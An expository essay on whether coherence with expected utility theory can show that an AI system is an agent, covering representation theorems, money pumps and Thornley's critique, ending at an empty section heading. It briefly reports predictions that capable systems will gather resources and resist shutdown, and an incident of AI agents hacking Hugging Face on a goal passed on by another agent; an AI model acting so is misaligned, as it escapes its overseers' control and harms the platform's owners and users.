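# Coherence and utility as tests of whether an AI system is an agent

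## Preferences, utility and the proposal that agents are coherent choosers

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to. People are the usual example of an agent, and rocks of a non-agent. People dispute whether many machines are agents. A prominent case is the language model with tools, a program that developers have trained to continue text and then connected to a web browser, a file system or a payment service, so that what it writes can have real effects, such as booking a flight. Nobody asks what a rock was trying to do when it rolled onto a road, but when such a system books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, as Levine observes in *Math for AI Safety* (2026).

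Physics alone does not distinguish agents from other things, since the same laws hold where there is a person and where there is none, as Biehl points out in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018). What makes some regions of space agents remains an open question. Holding together as a unit isn't enough, since a soap bubble does that. Philosophy has also helped less than one might expect. According to Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), philosophers of action have mostly studied healthy adult humans, whose agency nobody doubts, and so they have asked which stretches of human behaviour count as actions. With a machine, the more basic question is whether it is an agent at all.

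One long-standing proposal is that a system is an agent when its choices are coherent, meaning that they conform to the axioms of expected utility theory. These axioms are a short list of conditions on preferences, one of which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A system whose choices meet the conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. An observer can apply this test knowing only the system's choices and nothing about its internal workings. By comparison, List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.

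### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces most of the vocabulary with the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The walk can end in three ways, which decision theorists call outcomes: the walker is dry and unencumbered, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. A preference relation ranks options in pairs, according to which is at least as preferred as the other. This walker likes being dry and unencumbered best and being wet least. The walker would be indifferent between two options if each were at least as preferred as the other.

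The walker cannot pick an outcome directly, because nobody knows whether it will rain. Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery, an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. If the chance of rain is 0.6, the walker gets wet with probability 0.6 and stays dry and unencumbered with probability 0.4. Taking the umbrella guarantees the middling outcome of staying dry but having to carry it.

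A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred ones. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable the act makes each outcome:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and being wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and being dry and unencumbered 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it has 5, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella has expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the maximiser leaves it at home.

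So utilities have to carry more information than a ranking. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derived that information from preferences between lotteries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. Suppose the walker is offered a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. At some chance of the best outcome, the walker is indifferent between gambling and carrying the umbrella. With the first set of numbers that chance is one half, since 5 lies halfway from 0 to 10. With the second set it is one third, since 4 lies a third of the way from 2 to 8. The real chance of a dry walk is 0.4, which falls between the two, so the two walkers choose differently. Only these relative distances affect choices, so adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no choice.

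Preferences therefore come first, and utilities summarise them numerically. Older writers such as Bentham used "utility" for pleasure or happiness, but contemporary decision theorists usually treat it only as a measure of preference. In this sense, calling someone an expected-utility maximiser describes a pattern in what they prefer or choose, and does not imply that they calculate utilities. The course slides *Utilities* give the example of a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe, which is fully consistent with maximising expected utility although it contains no utilities or probabilities. The coherence proposal thus requires expected-utility representability, which means that there is a utility function, and where needed a set of probabilities, for which the system's choices maximise expected utility.

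Many economists equate preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, while most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The difference may be small for a person, since one can ask people what they think. But one can only observe a thermostat's behaviour, so anyone who applies the proposal to machines leans towards the economists' reading, at least at first.

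Two more terms describe choices made over time. Suppose the walker goes out every day, looks at the sky, and decides whether to take the umbrella. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given time, here every sky seen and every umbrella decision made. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, for each situation. "Take the umbrella when the sky is grey" is a policy. So is "take it if yesterday's walk was wet", though following it requires memory. Levine assigns utility to a complete course of events, from the first step to the last, so a maximiser is anything that follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

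### A definition, a norm and a prediction

The sentence "agents maximise expected utility" can express at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The proposal can be a definition, on which coherence is all or part of what makes something an agent. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) come close to this in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, which asks whether a purely quantum system could be an agent. They set three necessary conditions. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action that maximises expected utility, as when a person decides whether to walk to campus or take the bus. They soften the last condition by requiring only the ability to maximise, since real people often miss the best action, and they accept that other fields may need other concepts of agency.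 *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines agency relative to a particular utility function and standard of rationality. Part of a causal model counts as an agent in this sense if it responds rationally to that function, though the paper adds that there may be more to the philosophical concept. Both positions are weaker than the proposal that coherence alone makes something an agent.

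The proposal can also be read as a norm that agents ought to be coherent. Philosophers usually read it this way, and treat expected utility theory as a minimal account of rationality. Under the theory, people can want anything as long as their attitudes fit together. People depart from it in many real situations, but that doesn't settle how they should choose.

The norm that agents should be coherent is hard to reconcile with the definition of agents as coherent choosers. The norm can apply to agents only if an agent can be incoherent. If incoherence removed agency altogether, an incoherent chooser would not be an agent, so the norm would not apply to it. Someone who wants both claims has to loosen the definition, either by letting agency come in degrees or by requiring, as Adlam and colleagues do, a capacity for coherence rather than a perfect record.

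Finally, the sentence can be a prediction that capable AI systems will become coherent. Levine's argument for this is selection. An agent whose preferences run in a circle will pay to trade its way around the circle and end up poorer than it began, so competition may over time favour agents that a utility function describes well, even if nobody designed them that way. This could be true even if many present-day agents are incoherent. It could also be true without making the definition true, just as keeping good accounts would not be what makes something a firm even if every surviving firm did it.

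This section is about the definition, and the other two claims matter here as support for it. If incoherence always left a chooser worse off by its own preferences, coherence would look less like an arbitrary standard and more like a part of pursuing any goal. If competition eliminates incoherent systems, a coherence test should at least recognise as agents the most capable AI systems, which people have most reason to worry about.

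### The utility maximiser in economics and AI

Economics textbooks identify certain entities as agents who choose so as to maximise utility, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues note in *Discovering Agents* (2022). A typical example is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. Game theory studies several such agents together, so each has to consider how the others will optimise. In both fields, the modeller normally specifies the agents at the start and doesn't have to find them. The coherence proposal tries to turn this modelling assumption into a test of whether an unfamiliar object is an agent.

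*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) calls subjective expected utility, in which the probabilities are the agent's own, the de facto theory of rationality in AI and in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions with a numerical reward and adjusting the system to earn more of it. It is not safe to infer that the trained system maximises the objective made explicit in the reward function. Levine warns that a system trained on some reward often does not pursue that reward once people deploy it, especially where conditions differ from those in training.

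AI textbooks define agents and rational agents separately. *Intelligent Agents* (Tinelli and Russell, 2018), a set of course notes that draws on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. It defines a rational agent as one that tries to maximise some performance measure. The textbook section *Preferences and Utility* likewise uses the axioms to define when an agent is rational, and leaves readers to decide whether this matches their intuitive notion of rationality. Both use maximisation to distinguish rational agents from other agents, and neither argues that maximisation makes a system an agent. Wong complains that Russell and Norvig also assume, without argument, that AI systems are agents.

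Their classification of agents supports the same conclusion, because it treats the utility maximiser as one kind of agent among several. Adlam and colleagues summarise it as a ladder. At the bottom are simple reflex agents, which apply fixed rules to what they currently sense. Next come reflex agents with a small internal model, such as a robot vacuum that keeps track of where it has been. A goal-based agent compares possible actions by whether they reach some aim, as a robot taxi does when it searches for a route that arrives on time. At the top, a utility-based agent scores the routes for time, cost and comfort together and takes the best trade-off. Adlam and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for something close to this last kind, because they are interested in human-like deliberation.

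Levine, writing for mathematicians new to AI safety, describes two views of an agent: as a utility maximiser and, following theoretical neuroscience, as an active predictor. Instead of a utility function, an active predictor has a goal distribution g, which assigns higher probabilities to observations the agent would like more. The agent acts to make its observations unsurprising under g. For example, a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C would find being cold surprising, so it would put on a coat.

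The two views can be partly translated into each other. If the utility of a course of events is the sum of log g over its observations, then minimising expected surprise is equivalent to maximising expected utility. But the active predictor's score has a second term that gives direct value to the information an observation is expected to bring, whereas a utility maximiser values information only as a means to something else. Levine considers the utility view's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, and offers the predictor view as a way of modelling agents with limited computing power. So even someone who wants a mathematical account of goals and beliefs has an alternative to the coherence proposal.

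### Four test cases

A definition of agency has to classify particular things correctly, and four things are useful test cases because they differ in obvious ways.

Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Its effect is optimal, since no other rock would reduce the flow of water more. The rock senses nothing and does the same thing whatever happens.

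A thermostat responds to its surroundings by turning the heater on when the temperature drops below a set point and off when the room is warm enough. Russell, Norvig and Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on Russell and Norvig's book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots, while Adlam and colleagues regard the thermostat as agent-like only in a broad and metaphorical sense.

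The third case is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to play a game such as chess. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, no longer change. It takes in a position and outputs a move. Like the thermostat, it is a policy in the strict sense, a fixed rule from situations to actions. It differs from the thermostat in the range of situations it can handle and in having an obvious candidate for a utility function, since games end in a win, a draw or a loss.

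A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools. Its outputs act on an environment, and the results come back to it as new text. Lassiter and Bent show in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of such systems. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Neither definition mentions utility or coherence. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four properties of these systems. They persist over time, operate autonomously, pursue goals, and work in open environments for which nobody has a complete model of the task. It adds that their goals are often under-specified or in conflict, which makes it much harder than in chess to say what the utility function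 would be, or whose it is. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, hundreds of them took up the goal of hacking the site, and according to Levine that goal came from another AI agent and not from any human.

Most people would say that the rock is clearly not an agent and that the language-model agent is at least a serious candidate. Three objections suggest that coherence cannot separate even these two cases. First, the proposal excludes real agents, because people violate the axioms, or have no settled preference between some options, and still plainly act. Second, it admits everything, because if utilities can attach to whole histories then, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes, expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour, including the rock's. Third, its result depends on how one describes the system,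 since someone has to decide where the system ends, what its options are and which outcomes count before testing whether its choices cohere.

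## What the representation theorems prove

All three objections concern expected-utility representability, so it matters exactly what establishing it shows. Representation theorems link choices to utilities by proving that preferences can be represented in a certain numerical form if, or if and only if, they obey certain axioms. The simplest one involves no chance. If someone can compare any two of a finite set of options, and the comparisons never run in a circle, then the options can be ranked from worst to best and numbered. Any numbers in the right order will do. The theorems behind the coherence proposal add risk, so the numbers they yield represent more than an order.

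### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem in 1944. It starts from a finite set of outcomes and every possible lottery over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. It assumes that only the overall chance of each outcome matters, so a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as a single lottery with the odds multiplied out.

Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as preferred as B", A ≻ B for strict preference (A ≽ B but not B ≽ A), and A ~ B for indifference. Write [p A, (1−p) C] for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The four axioms are:

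- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The chooser can compare every pair of options.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The comparisons fit into a single order.
- Independence: for any C, and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B exactly when [p A, (1−p) C] ≽ [p B, (1−p) C]. Mixing the same chance of the same third thing into both options never changes their order.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, [p A, (1−p) C] ~ B. Some gamble between the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the middle one.

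Continuity may look like the least plausible axiom, because many people think they would refuse any gamble between gaining ten dollars and dying, however small the chance of death. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

The theorem is that preferences over these lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M.

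Suppose a chess player prefers winning (A) to drawing (B) and drawing to losing (C), and is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of winning and a 0.3 chance of losing. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The draw must have the same expected utility as the gamble, so

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We can use this number to predict choices the player has never faced. Let X be an even chance of winning or losing, and let Y be a 0.8 chance of a draw and a 0.2 chance of a loss. X has expected utility 0.5 and Y has 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the player should choose Y.

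The axioms give the same answer without any utilities. Since the player is indifferent between a draw and the 0.7 gamble, independence allows the gamble to replace the draw in Y. Y then becomes a 0.56 chance of winning and otherwise a loss, which is better than a 0.5 chance. A player who took X would have broken an axiom or changed preferences in the meantime.

The general proof works in the same way. By continuity, each outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Independence lets one replace the outcomes in a lottery with these gambles, so every lottery reduces to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and a higher chance of the best is always better. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the expected utility of a lottery is that chance.

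The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, because the chess player's utilities can be rescaled just as the walker's could. If winning is 5 and losing is 1, the same indifference puts the draw at 3.8, and Y still beats X, by 3.24 to 3. The theorem also proves that the utilities are unique up to scale and zero point, so no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the player's preferences. For instance, squaring the original utilities keeps the three outcomes in order but lowers the draw to 0.49. X would then beat Y, even though this player prefers Y.

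Utilities therefore do not show how much anyone cares about an outcome. Of two players with these preferences, one might be overjoyed to win, while the other might consider winning only the least bad result. For the same reason, saying that a chess network wants to win more than a thermostat wants a warm room is meaningless without a further standard of comparison.

The theorem also doesn't mention agents. It applies to any ordering of lotteries that satisfies the axioms. For example, if the prizes are parcels and the lotteries are ranked by the average weight of the parcel they yield, the ranking satisfies all four axioms and the "utility" is weight. The theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms, so their defenders use separate arguments such as money pumps, in which a chooser who breaks an axiom accepts a series of trades that together lose money.

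### Where the probabilities come from

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, every lottery comes with known odds, but most real choices do not. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have weather statistics for the region but still has to judge whether they apply today. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem deals with such cases by deriving the chooser's probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences.

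Savage replaced lotteries with acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and the states describe what the chooser is uncertain about and cannot control. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella is an act whose outcome is a soaking if it rains and a comfortable walk if it doesn't.

A person's choices between bets then show their beliefs. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if a fair coin lands heads presumably thinks rain is more likely than heads. Comparing rain with a longer series of tosses puts a number on this belief. Four tosses have sixteen equally likely results. If the person prefers betting on rain to betting on any nine of these results, but prefers betting on any ten of them to betting on rain, their probability of rain lies between 9/16 and 10/16. Using more tosses narrows the range.

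Savage's six axioms ensure that this method gives consistent answers. Preferences over acts must be complete and transitive. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, the chooser must ignore those states when comparing the acts. This condition, called the sure-thing principle, takes the place of the independence axiom. How good an outcome is must not depend on the state in which it occurs. The size of the prize must not affect which event the chooser would rather bet on. The chooser must strictly prefer at least one act to another. Finally, the states must be divisible into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference.

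If all six hold, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique up to scale and zero point, such that the chooser ranks every act f by

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summed over the states s.

Satisfying Savage's axioms is sufficient for a system to be representable as an expected utility maximiser, but it is not necessary. Someone who distinguishes just two states, rain and no rain, can maximise expected utility and still fail the last axiom, because two states cannot be divided finely enough.

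Savage's method also requires the states to be independent of the acts. That is awkward for a smoker deciding whether to quit. It would be natural to let the states be the different ages to which the smoker might live, but quitting affects how likely each of them is. Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids the problem by dropping the division into acts, states and outcomes. Everything becomes a proposition, including "it rains" and "I quit smoking", and every proposition the chooser thinks possible has both a probability and a desirability. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways in which it could come true, weighted by how likely each of them is given p:

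Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p).

The smoker can therefore weight a long life by its probability given quitting.

Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in 1966. It requires preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to meet two further conditions, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that if p and q are mutually exclusive, "p or q" is neither better than both nor worse than both. Impartiality is a test of equal probability. Suppose someone is indifferent between p and q, and also between "p or r" and "q or r", where r is better than p and q and excludes both. Then p and q must be equally probable, since otherwise r would carry more weight in one disjunction than in the other. The indifference should therefore persist for any r that excludes both. Jeffrey admitted that the impartiality axiom "is there because we need it".

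The theory's weakness is that it determines an agent's beliefs much less precisely than Savage's does. Unless the desirabilities are unbounded, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two propositions is more likely. Economists have largely ignored the theory, perhaps because they have traditionally hoped to infer beliefs from choices. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey got this right, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to settle exactly what someone believes.

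### What someone has to supply first

Each of these theorems starts from a complete ranking of a very large set of options, not from behaviour. Nobody will ever face most of those options.

| Theorem | What the preferences must rank | What someone fixes beforehand | What the theorem yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Every lottery over the outcomes | The outcomes and the odds | Utilities, unique up to scale and zero point |
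| Savage | Every assignment of outcomes to states | The outcomes and the states | One probability function, and utilities unique up to scale and zero point |
| Bolker-Jeffrey | Every proposition the chooser thinks possible | A set of propositions that one can subdivide without end | Probabilities and desirabilities, usually with rivals that fit as well |

Savage requires the chooser to have preferences about some acts that nobody could perform. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so to keep the value of an outcome independent of the state, one has to describe the outcome as "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's acts include every assignment of outcomes to states, so one of them yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

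A person can at least think about strange hypothetical options and rank them, but it is less clear where the ranking would come from in the four test cases.

A rock is never presented with options, so an observer has to imagine that it could have moved in order to attribute even one preference to it, such as the one in a reader's comment on the essay *On expected utility, part 1*, which describes a rock as "rationally pursuing a preference to just sit there". To apply the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the observer also has to invent the rock's ranking of every lottery between staying and moving, and would then be checking that invented ranking against the axioms.

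The thermostat has something more like options, since the heater could be on or off at each temperature, and room temperatures are natural candidates for the outcomes. Suppose the set point is 20°C. One observer might define the thermostat's disutility as the distance from 20, and another as the square of that distance. The first definition makes the thermostat indifferent between 18°C for certain and an even chance of 16°C and 20°C, while the second makes it strictly prefer 18°C. Its behaviour can't show which definition is right, because it responds only to the current temperature and not to gambles.

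The chess network faces gambles of a sort, since its opponent's replies are uncertain. An experimenter could give it positions in which one move forces a draw and another starts a risky attack, and try to infer the utility of a draw from the moves it plays. The inference also requires the network's own estimate of its chance of winning after the attack. The experimenter isn't given that estimate and cannot substitute the true chance, because the network's estimate might be wrong. The fact that the network always plays some move also doesn't establish completeness, because a forced choice may not reflect any ranking.

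Of the four, only the language-model agent can be asked what it prefers. It will compare lotteries over money, human lives or its own shutdown, so it can rank almost any options that someone can describe. But it may not choose the same way with real money and a working payment tool. An experimenter who mixes its answers with its actions may therefore be testing the coherence of two different sets of preferences.

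### From representation to beliefs and desires

Even if someone overcame these difficulties and found a system whose preferences satisfied every axiom, the system might not believe what P indicates or want what u measures. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue this in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. For example, one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. The philosopher Alan Hájek had made a similar point in 2008.

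Meacham and Weisberg illustrate the gap with Sherlock Holmes, who begins as an expected-utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, here meaning his dispositions to choose, unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in peril and is confident that a certain plan would put her there, yet he still follows the plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires. Perhaps no mind could be like this, but arguing so requires a claim about how beliefs and desires relate to choices, which the theorem does not contain.

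In 2007, Hájek and Lina Eriksson raised a related problem for Savage's definition of belief in terms of bets. Someone indifferent between all outcomes would have no preference about which event to bet on, but could presumably still think rain more likely than snow.

Lyle Zynda's argument, from 2000, is that the same preferences fit rival accounts of what the chooser believes. Savage's theorem guarantees only one probability function, but only on the assumption that the chooser combines it with utilities by the expected-utility rule. With a different rule, other measures of belief fit the choices equally well. Meacham and Weisberg give an example of such a measure, which replaces each probability p with

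f = 1/(1 − p) − 2.

On this scale, an impossible event gets −1, a fair coin landing heads gets 0, and a certain event gets infinity, so f is not a probability function. Take the walker who thought the chance of rain was 0.6. On the new scale, rain gets 0.5 and no rain gets about −0.33. Suppose the walker multiplies each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2). The multipliers are 0.6 and 0.4, so the walker makes the same decision about the umbrella. No choice could show whether the walker has probabilities and maximises expected utility, or uses f and this other rule instead.

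Zynda accepts that these are two notations for a single state of mind, and concludes that only the features common to every such representation are real. On this view, the walker really does think rain likelier than no rain, but there is no fact about how much likelier. Meacham and Weisberg object that this gives up too much, because the size of a difference in confidence seems to explain how long people take to choose. Nobody needs to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but the choice between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien takes longer. Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft paper, extends Zynda's example and examines when two representations are equivalent.

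An argument from coherence to real beliefs and desires therefore needs another premise, which Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy. According to this premise, if an agent's preferences have a unique probability and utility representation, that representation describes the agent's actual degrees of belief and utilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems themselves give no support to the claim about degrees of belief.

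Meacham and Weisberg argue that the premise fails both as an empirical claim and as a definition. As an empirical claim it lacks evidence, because people reliably violate the axioms and psychologists have no perfectly coherent humans to study. If it is true by definition, so that "belief" and "utility" just mean whatever the theorem yields, then it no longer concerns the beliefs and desires that people wanted to know about. The first objection may be weaker for machines, because researchers can build systems that come closer to coherence than people do and look inside them for states that correspond to P and u. But then the evidence for beliefs and desires would come from the inspection, not the theorem.

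A defender of the coherence proposal can avoid the dispute by claiming only that utilities summarise preferences. The utilities assigned to the injured Holmes are then not mistaken, because they still describe his preferences correctly and were never meant to describe anything else. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this makes the theorem redundant. To say that someone chooses as if maximising expected utility is then only to say that their preferences satisfy the axioms, which one already had to know to apply the theorem.

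Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) had already accepted this conclusion. "Maximise expected utility" is useless as advice, because people who violate the axioms have no utility function whose expectation they could maximise, and people who obey them are already maximising one. Dreier's alternative is "Attend to the Axioms!" A passage quoted in the forum post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* describes what this would mean for a woman considering a risky act. She would first work out her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including this one, then check that they were consistent, and if they were, she could do whatever she liked.

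Dreier's advice is also right for anyone who uses coherence to test for agency. The test checks whether the system satisfies the axioms over a stated set of options, and constructing a utility function afterwards adds no evidence that the system is an agent. The function is still useful, because three numbers for win, draw and loss can summarize a chess player's choices between infinitely many lotteries. But it cannot explain those choices. On the summary view, "the player took the draw because it had higher utility" means little more than that the player preferred the draw. Anyone who thinks, as List does, that an agent acts on beliefs and desires needs a different kind of evidence, because Holmes passes the test equally well before and after the blow to his head.

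## Money pumps and the claim that capable systems must be coherent

The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that leads an agent with certain preferences into a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is a course of action worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. If every violation of the axioms exposed a system to such losses, one might expect capable systems to satisfy the axioms. As an argument about AI, this becomes:

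1. Unless a system can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable AI systems can be represented as maximising expected utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with first sketching this argument in 2008, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with developing it from 2015. People who accept the argument often also predict that such systems will gather resources and resist shutdown.

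### Paying to go in circles

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utilities fit these preferences, because onion would need a higher utility than pineapple, pineapple than mushroom, and mushroom than onion.

Suppose this person has a slice of mushroom pizza, and a seller charges a penny for each swap. They pay one penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for onion, and a third to swap onion for mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and three pennies less. A hundred rounds would cost $3. Yudkowsky charges only for the first swap, but the person still loses a penny each round. If they had refused every swap, they would have the same slice and all their money.

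Any of the six strict rankings of the toppings would have prevented the loss, so the pump gives no reason to prefer one topping to another. The penny can stand for anything the person values, such as time. In Omohundro's version, a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

Yudkowsky also describes a money pump against people who violate independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 50% chance of getting nothing added to each, so independence requires the same preference in both. In the pump, a switch selects either the certain $1 million or the 90% gamble. It starts on the $1 million, and a coin toss will decide whether the person gets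 the selected option or nothing. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If they lose the toss, they have wasted the penny. If they win, they now face a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back.

Someone who foresaw the second payment would not make the first. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to simple pumps on similar grounds, since their victim treats each choice as the last when it could consider the whole series of offers. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a stricter standard, which requires that an agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decision problem it faced. To avoid the loss by planning, an agent whose preferences run in a circle must at some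 point turn down an option it strictly prefers.

### What the cited theorems assume

Yudkowsky acknowledges that these examples are not proofs and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers had cited and argued that none establishes the argument's first premise.

The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not mention losses, but Dutch book arguments do. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept one. Yudkowsky's example is someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. This person would trade an apple for 0.8 apples if heads and 0.8 apples if tails, because they value the two bets at 0.6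 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs but not preferences, and the same is true of Cox's theorem, which AI safety writers have also cited.

The complete class theorem comes closest to the result the argument requires. It concerns policies that choose an action for each possible observation. One policy strictly dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is not strictly dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability.

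The example of the walker with the umbrella roughly illustrates this. Taking the sound umbrella has utility 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it has utility 0 in rain and 10 otherwise. Taking a leaky umbrella might have utility 3 in rain and 5 otherwise. The sound umbrella dominates the leaky one, so the leaky one is not the best choice for any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1. Each of the other two policies is best for some chance of rain. Taking the sound umbrella is best if the chance is at least one half, and leaving it is best if the chance is at most one half.

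We can make these comparisons only if each result already has a single number, which requires the walker's preferences over the results to be complete and transitive. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes these two axioms, so it cannot show that a system which violates them will pursue a dominated strategy. Defenders of the argument need another way to establish completeness.

### The egg and the wedding album

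Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to choose something when facing two options, because there are two ways to lack a strict preference. One is indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an eleventh dollar. The other is a preferential gap, where the lack of preference persists after a small improvement to one option. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

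No utility function can represent a gap. If the album had the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, the egg would have the same utility with or without the dollar, but the person prefers the egg with the dollar.

The standard money pump against gaps, which Thornley traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang, has two decision points. The options are the egg (A), the egg minus a dollar (A−), and the album (B). The agent strictly prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them.

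- At the first point, the agent can keep A or move on to the second point.
- At the second point, it can take B or A−.

The agent might give up A, since it does not prefer A to B, and then take A−, since it does not prefer B to A−. It would then have A− when it could have had A. But its preferences do not require these choices, and keeping A at the start or taking B at the end would be equally consistent with them.

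Thornley suggests that an agent can protect itself from money pumps by never choosing an option strictly worse than one it previously turned down. An agent that has turned down the egg cannot then take the egg minus a dollar, so it takes the album. This rule acts as a tiebreaker and does not require the agent to fill the gap in its preferences.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its strict preferences, assuming that these preferences are transitive, that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose an agent has given up some option X and now faces Y and Z. The rule excludes Y because Y is strictly worse than X. This would make the agent act against its preferences only if it strictly preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, so an agent that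 had looked ahead would have kept X.

If the agent could not have known about the later offers, Thornley would blame its loss on ignorance. Similarly, failing to buy a winning lottery ticket does not show that someone's preferences are defective. The rule also requires a record of rejected options, or a plan that serves the same purpose. A chess network that receives only the current position has no such record, while a language-model agent may have the earlier offer in its memory but still has to use that information.

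The pump against cycles does not establish all of transitivity either. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that it covers cycles of strict preference but not other violations, such as preferring A to B and B to C but having a gap between A and C. Gustafsson (2022) offers pumps for each of the axioms, but Thornley notes that those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If the pump for completeness fails, the other three do not apply to agents with gaps.

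### Attempts to rescue completeness

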